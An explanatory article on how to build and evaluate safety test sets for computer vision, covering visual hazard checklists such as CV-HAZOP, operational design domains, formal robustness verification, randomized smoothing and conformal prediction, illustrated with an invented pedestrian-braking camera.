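# Testing computer vision for safety: how to build test sets that expose the causes of failure, and how to run the evaluation

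## What a vision test set is and what safety asks of it

Computer vision is the branch of computer science that extracts information from images and video, for instance to find obstacles, build a map or work out what each part of a scene shows. Driver assistance, self-driving cars and guided surgery rely on it, and in those uses an error can injure or kill someone. Engineers have no general way to prove a vision system safe, though they sometimes can for a small program, so most of the evidence comes from tests in which they feed the system images for which they already know the right answer and count how often it is wrong. A test set is a collection of such images with their answers.

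One familiar use is automatic emergency braking, in which sensors measure the road ahead and the car brakes by itself when a crash is close and the driver has not reacted. In 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, finalized a rule requiring this braking, with detection of pedestrians by day and in the dark, on new passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029. In November 2026 the agency proposed a two-year delay. Its administrator said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

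Suppose a manufacturer makes a front camera that must detect pedestrians in city streets, by day and at night, so that the car can brake for them. The camera and every figure about it from here on are invented, but the problems it raises are ordinary.

### From the scene to the brakes

Automatic braking for a pedestrian depends on a long chain of steps. Light from the sun or a headlamp falls on the person, and some of it reflects through the air and the windscreen into the camera lens. A sensor turns that light into a grid of numbers, the image. A model (here, a program that developers have trained on examples) computes an output from the numbers, and other software then decides whether to brake.

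In 2015 Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *CV-HAZOP*, described this chain as a flow of information. At the start the scene holds everything needed for the right answer, and each later step can lose or distort some of it. They trace every difficulty to the step where it first arises: a coat without texture belongs to the object, fog to the medium, too short an exposure to the camera's electronics. They use the term visual hazard for elements and relations known to be difficult for vision algorithms. In practice that means a condition in the scene, the light, the air or the camera that can make a vision system perform worse, such as glare or a dirty windscreen. (The paper's main product is a checklist of more than 900 of them.)

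A visual hazard can cause harm even when the system has no fault. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, uses a separate term, operational safety, for such risks. They include missed or false detections and disturbances such as fog, rain, shadows and sunlight.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents SMIRK, a research system for pedestrian braking that runs only in a driving simulator, along with its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When SMIRK's radar detects an object ahead, software calculates how many seconds remain before the car hits it. If fewer than four seconds remain, a neural network determines from the camera image whether the object is a pedestrian. If the network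 classifies it as one, and a second model does not reject the image as too unlike the training data, the car brakes with full force.

At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car covers about 78 metres in four seconds. The network must process at least ten images a second, so it has about 40 chances in that time to detect a pedestrian standing still on the road. Not all of them are useful, because the car has to start braking well before it reaches the pedestrian. Missing the pedestrian in one image need not cause a collision, but missing them in several consecutive images might.

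### Training data, test data and the right answer

Developers teach a model to detect pedestrians from examples rather than written rules. They collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians, called training data, and adjust the model's internal numbers until its output agrees with the marks. They keep other images, called test data, out of this process, since a model can do well on its own training images by fitting their peculiarities. The SMIRK team kept three collections: development data for training, internal test data for checking the model along the way, and verification data that had not influenced the training in any way. Machine-learning practitioners also use the term "validation set" for images used to tune a model during development, which is different from validation in the safety sense, explained below.

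*Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023) describes a test case as an input paired with the output the system should give. This correct output is the ground truth. For the invented camera, it consists of the rectangles that human annotators draw around every pedestrian in every test image.

Ground truth can be incomplete, especially in the parts of an image that are hard for vision algorithms. KITTI, a widely used collection of driving scenes, takes its ground truth for distance from a laser scanner. *CV-HAZOP* points out that reflections, transparent surfaces and very dark materials disturb the scanner as well as the algorithms. Ground truth was available for about 46 percent of the pixels overall, but for only 37 percent of those in areas that experts had marked as hazardous.

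### Kinds of output, and kinds of error

Classification gives one label to a whole image, such as "pedestrian present". Detection draws a box around each object and names it. Segmentation assigns a class (road, person, car, sky) to every pixel, and instance segmentation also separates one person's pixels from another's. The invented camera does detection.

A false negative occurs when the system misses a pedestrian, and a false positive occurs when it reports a pedestrian who isn't there. In a braking system, the two errors can cause different accidents. In their hazard analysis, Borg and colleagues rated the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high but noted that the driver can still brake. They rated "ghost braking", or braking for a pedestrian who isn't there, as slightly less severe, but the driver has practically no chance to counteract it. Ghost braking also happens outside simulators.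 In 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle on the road, and some of the trucks came to a complete stop in their lane (Land Line, 2026, *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*).

In object detection, there is no meaningful number of correct "nothing here" answers, because an image contains endless empty rectangles. The SMIRK team therefore set its limit in false positives per image (0.1 percent, within 80 metres) and kept the ordinary rate for false negatives (at most 7 percent, within 50 metres).

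For segmentation the usual score is intersection over union, or IoU. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, in *WildDash*, a driving test set that they built around visual hazards, give the standard definition. For each class,

IoU = true positives / (true positives + false positives + false negatives),

and the mean over all classes is the mIoU. Take a tiny image of 100 pixels, of which 10 show a pedestrian and 90 show road. Suppose the system marks 8 pixels as pedestrian, 6 of them correctly. That makes 6 true positives, 2 false positives and 4 false negatives, so the IoU for the pedestrian is 6/12, or 0.50. For the road it is 88/94, or 0.94. The mIoU is 0.72.

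If the system misses the pedestrian and labels everything as road, the pedestrian's IoU drops to 0, the road's is 0.90 and the mIoU is 0.45. The share of correct pixels falls only from 94 percent to 90, so anyone who read only that figure would hardly notice that the system had missed the pedestrian.

### Verification, validation and benchmarks

Software engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it does its real task well enough, including under difficult conditions. For the invented camera, confirming that the software processes each image within the time limit, or that it never swaps the red and blue channels, is verification. Finding out whether it detects a man in a dark coat on a wet street at eleven at night is validation, and engineers have little to base that on except test images and ground truth.

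Some related documents use "verification" and "validation" differently. According to Borg and colleagues, ISO 21448, the standard on hazardous behaviour in road vehicles that have no fault, uses "verification" for tests on hazardous scenarios that the developers already know about and "validation" for the search for unknown ones. Both count as validation in the sense used here.

People often confuse benchmarking with validation because both use images, ground truth and a score. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel et al.) distinguishes the two. Benchmarking runs several systems on a fixed dataset to rank them. Validation tries to show that one system can reliably solve its task even under difficult conditions, so testers use difficult cases to look for its shortcomings. The paper concludes that "benchmarking sets are not suited for validation."

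A benchmark can rank two systems correctly without revealing a dangerous defect they share. Suppose system A finds 98 percent of the pedestrians in a benchmark and system B finds 97 percent, but both miss everyone who stands in front of a low sun. If the benchmark has no images with a low sun, A ranks first and the defect goes unnoticed. If it has a few, A may still rank first. *CV-HAZOP* also reports that practitioners often see systems with high scores on public benchmarks do poorly in the real world. The paper gives no measurements for this, but its explanation, that small, fixed datasets are applied to an open world, is plausible.

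That conclusion needs one qualification. Three years later, two of the same researchers and three others published *WildDash*, itself a public benchmark. It records the hazards in each of its 156 hidden test images, so a developer can find out which conditions make a system worse. A benchmark can therefore serve in part as a safety test if its makers choose images for their difficulty and report results by hazard, though the makers of most older benchmarks did neither.

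### The conditions a system is built for

A test cannot sensibly cover every condition. The operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions under which a system is meant to work. In the European Commission's regulation on fully automated vehicles, these conditions include environment, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Developers of driver assistance also write ODDs. The ODD for SMIRK is deliberately narrow: a single-lane rural road with clear markings, clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, no other traffic, no dirt on the sensors, and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

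The invented camera has a far harder ODD, which might be city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and at night, in dry weather, rain, mist or light snow. Conditions on real streets will not always stay within those limits. The British standards body BSI (2023) has a separate term, target operational domain, for the conditions a system may actually meet where it is deployed, and notes that some of these may lie outside the ODD. For example, light snow may turn into a blizzard, and few drivers will stop because the ODD excludes it.

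Testers therefore need inputs from both inside and outside the specification. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, borrow three categories from software testing. Positive test cases are normal inputs that should give the system no trouble, such as a woman on a crossing at noon. Border cases lie at the edge of the specification, and the system should still handle them, for example when the same woman is half hidden by a van, at dusk, in rain. Negative test cases lie outside the specification, and the system should signal that it cannot answer, as when snow covers the windscreen. An empty street is a positive case because it is a normal input, even though the right answer is "no pedestrian".

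The 15 negative cases in *WildDash* include an upside-down street, a close-up of a white wall, pure sensor noise, an aquarium and a road scene made of toys. Zendel argues for including such cases because, with positive cases alone, a guess can only raise the score and admitting failure never does. Developers who tune a system on that score end up with one that always gives an answer, even when the camera provides no usable image. *WildDash* concedes that the boundary between positive and negative cases is fuzzy; a situation is not clearly negative just because the specification doesn't mention it.

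### Three thousand scenes, and two questions

The manufacturer of the invented camera has a test set of 3,000 independent scenes, meaning that each comes from a different place and time. Thirty frames of a woman on a crossing count as one scene, because a system that misses her in one frame will probably miss her in the next.

The testers also record which hazards each scene contains, using ten groups taken from *WildDash*: blur, coverings on the road surface, lens distortion, the car's own bonnet in the picture, objects that hide other objects, overexposure, underexposure, particles such as rain or fog, people and things of unusual appearance, and smudges, drops or reflections on the windscreen. They rate the severity of each group as none, low or high. High means the hazard clearly affects large parts of the image or changes how people or vehicles look.

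*CV-HAZOP* opens with the two questions that determine whether a test set is good: which situations should the test data cover, and have the testers done enough to reach a conclusion?

No test set can include every possible image, so its designers must choose what to cover, however many images they collect. An image of 640 by 480 pixels with 256 grey levels can take about 10^739,811 forms. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger propose dividing the possibilities into classes, such as all images with glare, and testing representatives of each. They aim to replace a million kilometres of test driving with "the right 100 km", but no one has shown that 100 km would be enough. The approach also depends on one image with glare representing others, although headlamps on a wet road and a low winter sun may defeat a system in different ways. Hazards can also combine, and ten groups at three severities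 allow 3^10, or 59,049, combinations, roughly twenty times the number of scenes the manufacturer has. Zendel concedes in his thesis that no definitive test set exists for an open world, nor even a mathematical description of one.

Whether the testers have done enough depends on how many scenes cover each situation. A set of three thousand scenes might include only four that combine night, rain and a smeared windscreen. If the camera finds the pedestrian in all four, that is weak evidence that it would do so on a thousand such nights.

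## What formal proof can do for a vision system, and when tests can stand in for it

A vision system that misses no pedestrians on four rainy nights may still miss one on the fifth. A mathematical proof would cover every case that meets its conditions, including cases nobody has photographed. Researchers have written programs that find such proofs for neural networks, but these programs can currently prove only much narrower claims than "the camera detects pedestrians".

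### The property that tools try to prove

The usual property is local robustness. Take an image x₀ and a small number ε (epsilon). A network is locally robust at x₀ if it gives the same answer for every image in which no pixel differs from the same pixel of x₀ by more than ε. In symbols,

if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then f(x) = f(x₀),

where f(x) is the network's answer for the image x. Researchers usually scale brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Since an ordinary image has 256 grey levels, ε = 1/255 lets each pixel become one level lighter or darker, which hardly anyone would notice.

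Proving this is verification in the strict sense, because the property is an exact specification that the network either meets or doesn't. Testing could not come close to checking every case. In a greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels, allowing each pixel to change by one level up or down gives most pixels three possible values, so a single photograph has about 10^146,572 variants, and a proof has to cover all of them at once.

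### Bounding a network layer by layer

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results, and in many vision networks it then replaces a negative sum with zero. A verifier, the program that searches for the proof, starts from the range of values each pixel may take. It uses these ranges to calculate a range for every neuron in the first layer, then the second, and so on to the output.

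The simplest version is called interval bound propagation, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the rule for one layer. If W is the table of weights, the range for each neuron is centred at W·x₀ and extends |W|·ε in each direction, where |W| is W with the minus signs removed. So a neuron's sum can move up or down by at most ε times the total size of its weights.

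An invented network, small enough to work through by hand, takes two pixels as input, x₁ and x₂, with brightness 0.6 and 0.4 in the original image. The first neuron computes x₁ + x₂ and the second computes x₁ − x₂. The output is the first neuron minus the second, and the network classifies the image as "pedestrian" if the output is above zero. For the original image, the neurons give 1.0 and 0.2, so the output is 0.8 and the classification is "pedestrian".

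If each pixel can change by up to 0.1, each neuron's sum can move by at most 0.2, because the neuron has two weights of size 1. The first neuron then lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the second between 0 and 0.4. The output can't fall below 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. That is above zero, so the verifier has proved that the answer stays the same for ε = 0.1.

With ε = 0.25, the property is true, but the calculation fails to prove it. The first neuron now lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The second sum lies between −0.3 and 0.7, and the neuron replaces negative values with zero, so its value lies between 0 and 0.7. The lower bound on the output is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, which is too low to prove the property. No image can produce this output, because the first neuron only falls to 0.5 if x₁ is as dark as allowed, and the second only reaches 0.7 if x₁ is as bright as allowed. The calculation misses this because it bounds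 each neuron separately.

Stronger verifiers keep the formulas as well as the ranges, and split the problem into cases where they have to, a technique called branch and bound. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the output is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.3. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, the second neuron gives zero and the output is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.5. The output is above zero in both cases, so the property holds for ε = 0.25 after all. At ε = 0.4 no method could prove the property, because x₂ can drop to zero, and the image (0.6, 0) gives an output of exactly zero. A verifier would report that image as a counterexample.

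A neuron whose output may or may not be zero gives a verifier two cases to check. Twenty such neurons give about a million cases, and a large vision network can have many thousands of them. Verifiers therefore check the two cases separately only for the neurons where that seems to help most, and they stop when they reach a time limit.

### What current tools can prove

The best public measure of these programs is an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools run on cloud computers of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong result. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines layer-by-layer bounds with branch and bound, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent.

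That figure is a poor guide to how well proof works for cameras, because nearly a third of the problems involve classifying sentences with very small networks, and the people who proposed the problems often chose them to be suitably difficult. The winner's results on five of the vision tasks show the limits better.

| Task and network | Permitted change | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
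| Everyday objects, 138 million parameters | from one pixel value to all 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Indoor objects, 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters | camera movements of, for example, 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small images, vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters | 1/255 on every pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Small images, six networks trained to make proofs easier | 1/255 to 8/255 on every pixel | 27 | 11 | 22 |
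| Traffic signs, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | radius from 1 to 15, apparently in grey levels | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights. The first row shows that a tool can sometimes handle a large network, but it covers only 18 problems, and some of them alter very few pixels. In the second row, the camera may move only about a tenth of the width of a human hair. The vision transformers, a type of network now common, are deliberately shallow and narrow so that verifiers can handle them, and they classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly.

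Developers can also train a network so that proofs about it become easier, but this makes it less accurate. One network in the fourth row classifies 83.5 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images (a standard collection of tiny photographs) correctly, and the verifier could prove that the correct answer survives a change of 2/255 for 66.0 percent of them. For a similar network at 8/255, the figures are 57.2 and 35.5 percent. Ordinary networks score well above 90 percent on the same images, so a manufacturer would have to accept many more errors on unaltered images to get the proofs.

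The property to be proved is harder to state for object detection, because the output is a set of boxes. In the competition's detection task, the property holds if at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 such properties for a much reduced version of the YOLOv2 detector on images of 52 by 52 pixels. None of the competition's tasks uses a dedicated pedestrian detector. According to *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on making detectors more robust, Nirala and Sarkar certified a runway detector on image sections of 128 by 128 pixels, about a twentieth of the area of a 640 by 480 image. *LipSSD* describes formal methods as "not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets".

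Other researchers have kept the networks small and made the permitted changes more realistic. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) work out how each pixel changes as the camera moves or turns, bound that change between straight lines, and pass the bounds to a verifier. Their method suits flat objects such as runways, road markings and traffic signs, and assumes that nothing starts to block them as the view changes. It exposed systematic weaknesses to camera motion in some of the competition's networks, and practical weaknesses in a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible.

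A pedestrian isn't flat, so the method doesn't cover a camera that moves sideways past one. But rotating the camera about its own centre doesn't change which objects hide which, so the formula then holds for a scene of any shape. For the invented camera, that would in principle allow a useful proof that a slightly crooked bracket won't make the system miss a given pedestrian.

All this depends on the verifier being correct. The competition counted 94 wrong or unsupported results from the fourth-place tool and one from the winner. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the winner managed 123. The proposers had already removed most images with a counterexample, so that task is a poor check on whether ACT's claims are true. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports faults in the design and code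 of earlier certifiers. Rounding is a smaller concern, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic but a car's computer rounds. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term goal of requiring tools to supply their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

### The specification gap

Faster computers would help with much of this, but engineers would still need a specification. A specification is easier to write for ACAS Xu, another of the competition's tasks. ACAS Xu is a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers can write down what the network must advise in a given range of situations. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems.

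A single pixel has no such meaning. Zendel and colleagues ask how anyone could mathematically describe all possible images that show a tree. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about pedestrians, whose appearance nobody can specify in all its varieties well enough for a rule-based program to recognise them every time. That is why developers turned to learning from examples. Anyone who could write down exactly which grids of numbers show a pedestrian would already have a pedestrian detector and would not need the network.

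Local robustness gets around this specification gap by using a person's label. An annotator labels x₀ as showing a pedestrian, and we assume that the label still holds after a tiny change to the pixels. Each proof therefore covers only the neighbourhood of one chosen image. If none of the manufacturer's 3,000 scenes has a low sun, no proof that starts from them covers that condition. Even the 66.0 percent above is a test score, since it is a share of 10,000 test images and doesn't account for conditions missing from them.

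Robustness also doesn't guarantee correctness. A network that misses the woman in x₀ may miss her in every other image in the neighbourhood, and one that answers "pedestrian" to every image is robust everywhere.

Engineers can't close the gap by making ε larger, either. Suppose a man in a black coat stands in front of a white wall and the picture shifts by one pixel. Some pixels along the edge of the coat go from black to white, so ε has to be close to 1 to include the shifted picture. At ε = 1 the neighbourhood contains every possible image, and no useful network gives them all the same answer. Durand and colleagues explain that a neighbourhood big enough to include a new viewpoint also includes many images that no camera would produce, and the bounds become too loose to prove anything. They place snow and lens flare even further from the original image than a new viewpoint.

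One solution is to have a second network define the scenes. In another of the competition's tasks, a generator receives a distance and four numbers representing the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The verifier checks whether another network's estimate of the distance in the picture stays close to the distance requested. The two leading tools settled 20 of the 21 problems. This property is much more meaningful than a limit on pixel changes, but a proof covers only the pictures the generator can make. Tests are still needed to check whether those pictures resemble real streets.

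### Testing one member of each class

Without a specification of the task, testers rely on the equivalence classes of images that Zendel and colleagues propose, and test a member of each. These tests can replace a proof only if every class satisfies a uniformity assumption, which is that if the system handles one member correctly, it handles all of them correctly.

In ordinary software, the assumption is often reasonable. For example, a program that sounds a warning above 50 km/h runs the same instructions at 20 km/h and 30 km/h, so a tester who checks 20 learns a good deal about 30. The tester can also read the code, see that the behaviour changes at 50, and add tests on either side of it.

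A network has no such line to read. The two-neuron example has two branches, one for images in which the first pixel is brighter and one for the rest, and a real network has an enormous number of them. But these branches depend on pixel values and have no obvious relation to "night" or "glare". Willers and colleagues point out that people analyse a difficult scene by its lighting, objects and movements, whereas the network's failures arise at the level of the data. Two images that a tester would put in the same class may therefore fall into different branches, and nobody can see the boundary between them.

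Adversarial examples show that uniformity can fail even within the narrowest class a tester could reasonably define, one photograph and its near-identical neighbours. These examples differ from an original image by a change too small to matter to a person, yet the system gives them a different answer. A broader class such as "all images with glare" contains countless such neighbourhoods, so if uniformity fails within one of them, it also fails for the broader class.

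The competition report allows a rough count of how often it fails. Of the 10,000 test images for the network mentioned above, 8,354 received the correct answer. The verifier proved 6,604 robust at 2/255 and ran out of time on 658. That leaves about 1,090 images, or 11 percent of the total, that the network classified correctly although it gave a wrong answer to a nearly identical image. Its developers had trained it to resist exactly these changes. The traffic-sign networks did worse: the winning tool found a counterexample for 36 of 45 properties and proved none, although two of the three networks recognise more than 95 percent of ordinary German signs. (The 45 properties come from only nine images, so they don't show how common the problem is.)

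The strict form of the assumption is therefore false for neural networks, and passing one test doesn't show that a network would pass on the rest of the class. How much this matters for safety depends on what produces the images. A verifier searches for the worst image in a neighbourhood, whereas rain alters images without regard to whether the network will fail. If only a tiny share of the neighbouring images cause failure, random noise may almost never produce one. Testers can then make a weaker assumption, that the failure rate among the members they test is close to the rate in the whole class. For that they need to test many members, drawn fairly from the class. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, doubt that images can be drawn fairly in many domains.

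The weaker assumption isn't safe everywhere either. Willers and colleagues list ordinary noise, certain weather, small shifts or rotations, and deliberate attacks among the things that disrupt networks. An attacker can put up a printed pattern in the street without breaking into the car's computer. An average over test scenes is poor evidence of safety against such an attacker, because the attacker chooses the scene. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) says that attackers keep adapting to defences that rest on experiment alone, and gives this as the motive for seeking guarantees.

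### Guarantees from repeated sampling

Randomized smoothing offers a guarantee without tracing bounds through the network. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most frequent answer. A small change to the original image barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. If a share p of all possible noisy copies (more than half) would receive the answer "pedestrian", that answer is safe for any change smaller than

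R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Here the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, a different measure from ε.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the model labels all 1,000 noisy copies "pedestrian". The testers can then be 99.9 percent confident that p is above 0.99, which gives R = 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. An attacker would reach that limit by changing a single pixel by more than half the brightness range, or by changing each of the 307,200 pixels in a 640 by 480 image by about a quarter of one grey level.

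The method needs no access to the weights and works with networks too large for a formal verifier, but its guarantee applies only if the car runs the smoothed system rather than the plain network. A variant for detectors, median smoothing, also limits how far the corners of a box can move. According to *LipSSD*, the developers of median smoothing ran the detector 2,000 times for each smoothed detection. At the ten images a second that SMIRK needs, that would be 20,000 runs a second. The network must also recognise a pedestrian through heavy noise, which usually lowers its accuracy.

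Conformal prediction provides a different kind of statistical guarantee. Testers measure how far a detector's boxes fall short of the true ones on a set of calibration images, then enlarge all later boxes by a margin that would have been enough for, say, 95 percent of them. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies this to aircraft landing. It counts a detection as robust only if the box encloses the whole runway and still fits it reasonably well, because the estimate of the aircraft's position becomes unreliable with fewer than three visible runway corners. The guarantee covers real images, including their fog and shadows, whereas smoothing covers only small changes to the pixels. But it holds only on average, so a detector could reach 95 percent overall and fail on most landings at dusk. It also no longer holds if the images in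 use differ from the calibration set.

### Dividing the claims for the invented camera

Engineers writing the safety case for the invented camera can sort its claims by whether they can be stated exactly. "The brake command follows within 100 milliseconds of the third consecutive detection" is an exact claim about the software behind the detector. That software receives only a few quantities, such as speed, distance and the detector's last few results, and conventional proof is often practical for a program of that size. "No change of one grey level per pixel hides the pedestrian in this image" is also exact. Tests can refute it but can't establish it, so a safety case that relies on it needs a proof. "The camera finds pedestrians in city streets at night" can't be stated exactly in terms of pixels, so engineers have to support it with tests, which give an estimated rate.

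Tests and proofs can use the same images. Suppose the test set has 300 night scenes with a pedestrian, and the system detects the pedestrian in 290 of them. The engineers then use a verifier to check whether turning the camera by up to half a degree, the tolerance of its bracket, could change any of those 290 results. (With current tools they would probably need a smaller network and cropped images.) The verifier proves that the result can't change in 210 scenes, finds a counterexample in 50 and runs out of time on 30. The ordinary test score is 97 percent, but only 70 percent of the scenes have a proof, since the 30 undecided ones count as unproved. The 50 counterexamples are the most useful result, because each gives a specific camera angle at which the system misses the pedestrian, which the developers can render, study and add to later tests. The 210 proofs cover only those scenes, not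 streets outside the test set.

The contents of the test set can also be specified exactly. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a collection of runway images, describes a procedure by Cappi and colleagues that turns the operational design domain of a landing system into requirements on the images and then checks the dataset against them. The manufacturer could do the same with its 3,000 scenes and establish with certainty whether they include pedestrians at night in the rain, as long as somebody has listed that condition as a requirement.

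## Listing the causes of failure before any images are collected

Before collecting any images, engineers should list the conditions they will check the test set against. People who start from existing images tend to list what those images show. A team with images only from summer driving, for example, may never think of headlamps reflected in wet snow.

Chemical engineers use a procedure called the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, to identify what can go wrong in a plant before it does. In 2015, Zendel and colleagues applied HAZOP to computer vision and produced CV-HAZOP, the checklist of more than 900 visual hazards.

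### How a HAZOP works

According to Qi, Conmy and colleagues in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, engineers have used HAZOP for about 50 years. A team of specialists divides a system into elements and describes each by a few attributes, such as flow or timing. The team combines every attribute with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than", and works out what each combination could mean. For a tank that mixes a liquid with an additive, "less" could mean too little additive. For each combination, the specialists write down what might cause the problem, what harm might follow and what would prevent it. The procedure assumes that a problem can arise only when something deviates from what the designers intended.

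Safety engineers have two other common methods. In failure modes and effects analysis, they list the ways each component can fail. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work backwards through its causes. For example, a car hits the one in front if it is going too fast and doesn't brake hard enough, and each of those conditions has its own causes.

Zendel and colleagues chose HAZOP because it works even when analysts know little about the system at the start, and because its guide words prompt ideas that the other methods would not. The choice makes sense for vision. An engineer knows from experience how a brake valve can fail, but a low sun can spoil the image from a camera that hasn't failed. A team could easily start a fault tree with "the system misses a pedestrian", but it would then fill the branches with causes it already knew.

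### From 52 parameters to 947 entries

CV-HAZOP divides the path from the scene to the output into seven locations: light sources, the medium (usually air), the single object, several objects together, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. It describes these locations with 52 parameters in total. For example, the parameters for the medium are transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties such as polarization, and particles.

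The team used 17 guide words. Seven are standard in any HAZOP, and the team adapted or added five for space, such as "in front of / behind", and five for time, such as "faster / slower". Pairing the 17 guide words with the 52 parameters gives 884 combinations. Some had no meaning that anyone could find; "close" and "remote", for example, don't apply to a camera's electronics. Others had several meanings, so the final list has 947 entries. At least three team members covered each location, working separately before they compared and discussed their results. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger put the whole effort at nine experts and one year.

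The published *CV-HAZOP Checklist* applies the guide words "in front of" to the parameter "position" of the location "light sources". One meaning the analysts found is that two lamps stand in a row, so that light falls on the wrong side of objects. Another is that the light source is part of the scene, in front of the camera, where it may shine directly into the lens and overexpose part of the picture. Further rows add lens reflections, false rays and blooming, in which brightness spills into neighbouring pixels. For the invented camera, the light source could be a low sun at the end of a street, with a pedestrian somewhere in the white area around it.

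Taken literally, the combination of "object", "reflectance" and "no" describes an object that reflects no light. No coat is that black, so the practical case is a surface dark enough that the camera records neither texture nor shading, even in a well-lit scene. The consequence is a uniform dark patch in the image, and the hazard is that the invented camera can't separate a man in a black coat from the dark doorway behind him.

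Going through every combination also produces entries that nobody needs. For a light source that moves "faster" than expected, the checklist includes relativistic effects and Doppler shift, neither of which matters for a car at 50 km/h. Several other rows contain only the word "missing".

### Cutting the list to a task

The 947 entries are meant for any vision system, so a team has to decide which apply to its own. The team first writes down the task and the conditions under which the system should work. Then it checks each entry to see whether the situation can occur and whether it would harm this system, and rewrites entries that are too general.

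Zendel and colleagues tried this on stereo vision, in which a program compares pictures from two side-by-side cameras and works out distance from how far each point shifts between them. They covered indoor rooms and outdoor roads, including snow, fog and rain, and assumed greyscale pictures, perfectly synchronized cameras and no memory of earlier frames. Six experts, some of them new to the method, judged 289 entries relevant and 552 not applicable. For the other 106, about one in nine of all entries, they couldn't tell from existing test images whether the hazard was present without more background knowledge. They also had to make about a fifth of the relevant entries more specific.

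Zendel and colleagues reported in 2017 that different analysts could read the same general entry from this first attempt in considerably different ways. If one person takes "part of light source is visible" to mean a lamp behind a tree and another takes it to mean a lamp at the edge of the picture, they will disagree about which images contain the hazard.

In the revised method, the team therefore agrees on one description per entry that states as precisely as possible what a test image has to show. The entry about the lamp became "L.s. in image is cut apart by image border" ("L.s." stands for light source). The team also merges duplicates and revises the list again after analysts first use it, because misunderstandings often appear only then.

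For stereo vision, they left out most hazards that involve time and started with about 750 entries. They quickly discarded those that were clearly out of scope, discussed the remaining 350, and ended with 117. The 2015 list for almost the same task had 289 entries. The new list was shorter largely because they removed duplicates and extreme cases. So a claim that a test set contains 70 percent of the relevant hazards means little without the list.

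### Whether the listed hazards cause errors

A hazard that experts imagined might not affect a real system. To find out, Zendel and colleagues ran six stereo algorithms on three public collections: 26 image pairs from Middlebury 2006 and 23 from Middlebury 2014, both indoors, and 194 street scenes from KITTI. Experts looked for each of the 289 hazards in each collection and outlined at least one example of every hazard they found there, making 236 outlines in all. A pixel counted as an error if the algorithm gave no answer or calculated a shift that was off by more than two pixels.

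The researchers then compared the share of wrong pixels inside the outlines with the share in whole images. If an algorithm gets 10 percent of all pixels wrong and 16 percent of those inside the outlines, the ratio is 1.6. They calculated 18 ratios, one for each of six algorithms on each of three collections. All were above 1, ranging from 1.05 to 2.23, with a median of 1.63.

The researchers checked whether error rates were higher in hazard areas only because those areas came from difficult pictures or were small. For each outlined area, they also tested a box with the same size and centre as the outline, and a box of that size at a random place in the same picture. The algorithms did about as well in the random boxes as in whole images. They did worse in the boxes centred on the hazard, and in most cases worse still inside the exact outline. This is good evidence that the difficulty lies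 in the marked areas and not in the choice of pictures or the size of the regions.

Both extremes, 1.05 and 2.23, come from KITTI, whose results are much more erratic than the others. On the two indoor collections, the ratios range from 1.15 to 1.97. The KITTI comparison leaves out the many pixels that have no ground truth. These are especially common in the hazard areas and may well be the hardest ones, in which case the KITTI ratios are too low.

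The design can't show that the checklist helped, because no group of experts marked difficult areas without it. People who know stereo vision might have outlined much the same areas anyway. Most hazards had only one or two examples per collection, too few to tell which entries matter most. The design also can't show what the checklist is missing, since nobody could outline a hazard that wasn't on it.

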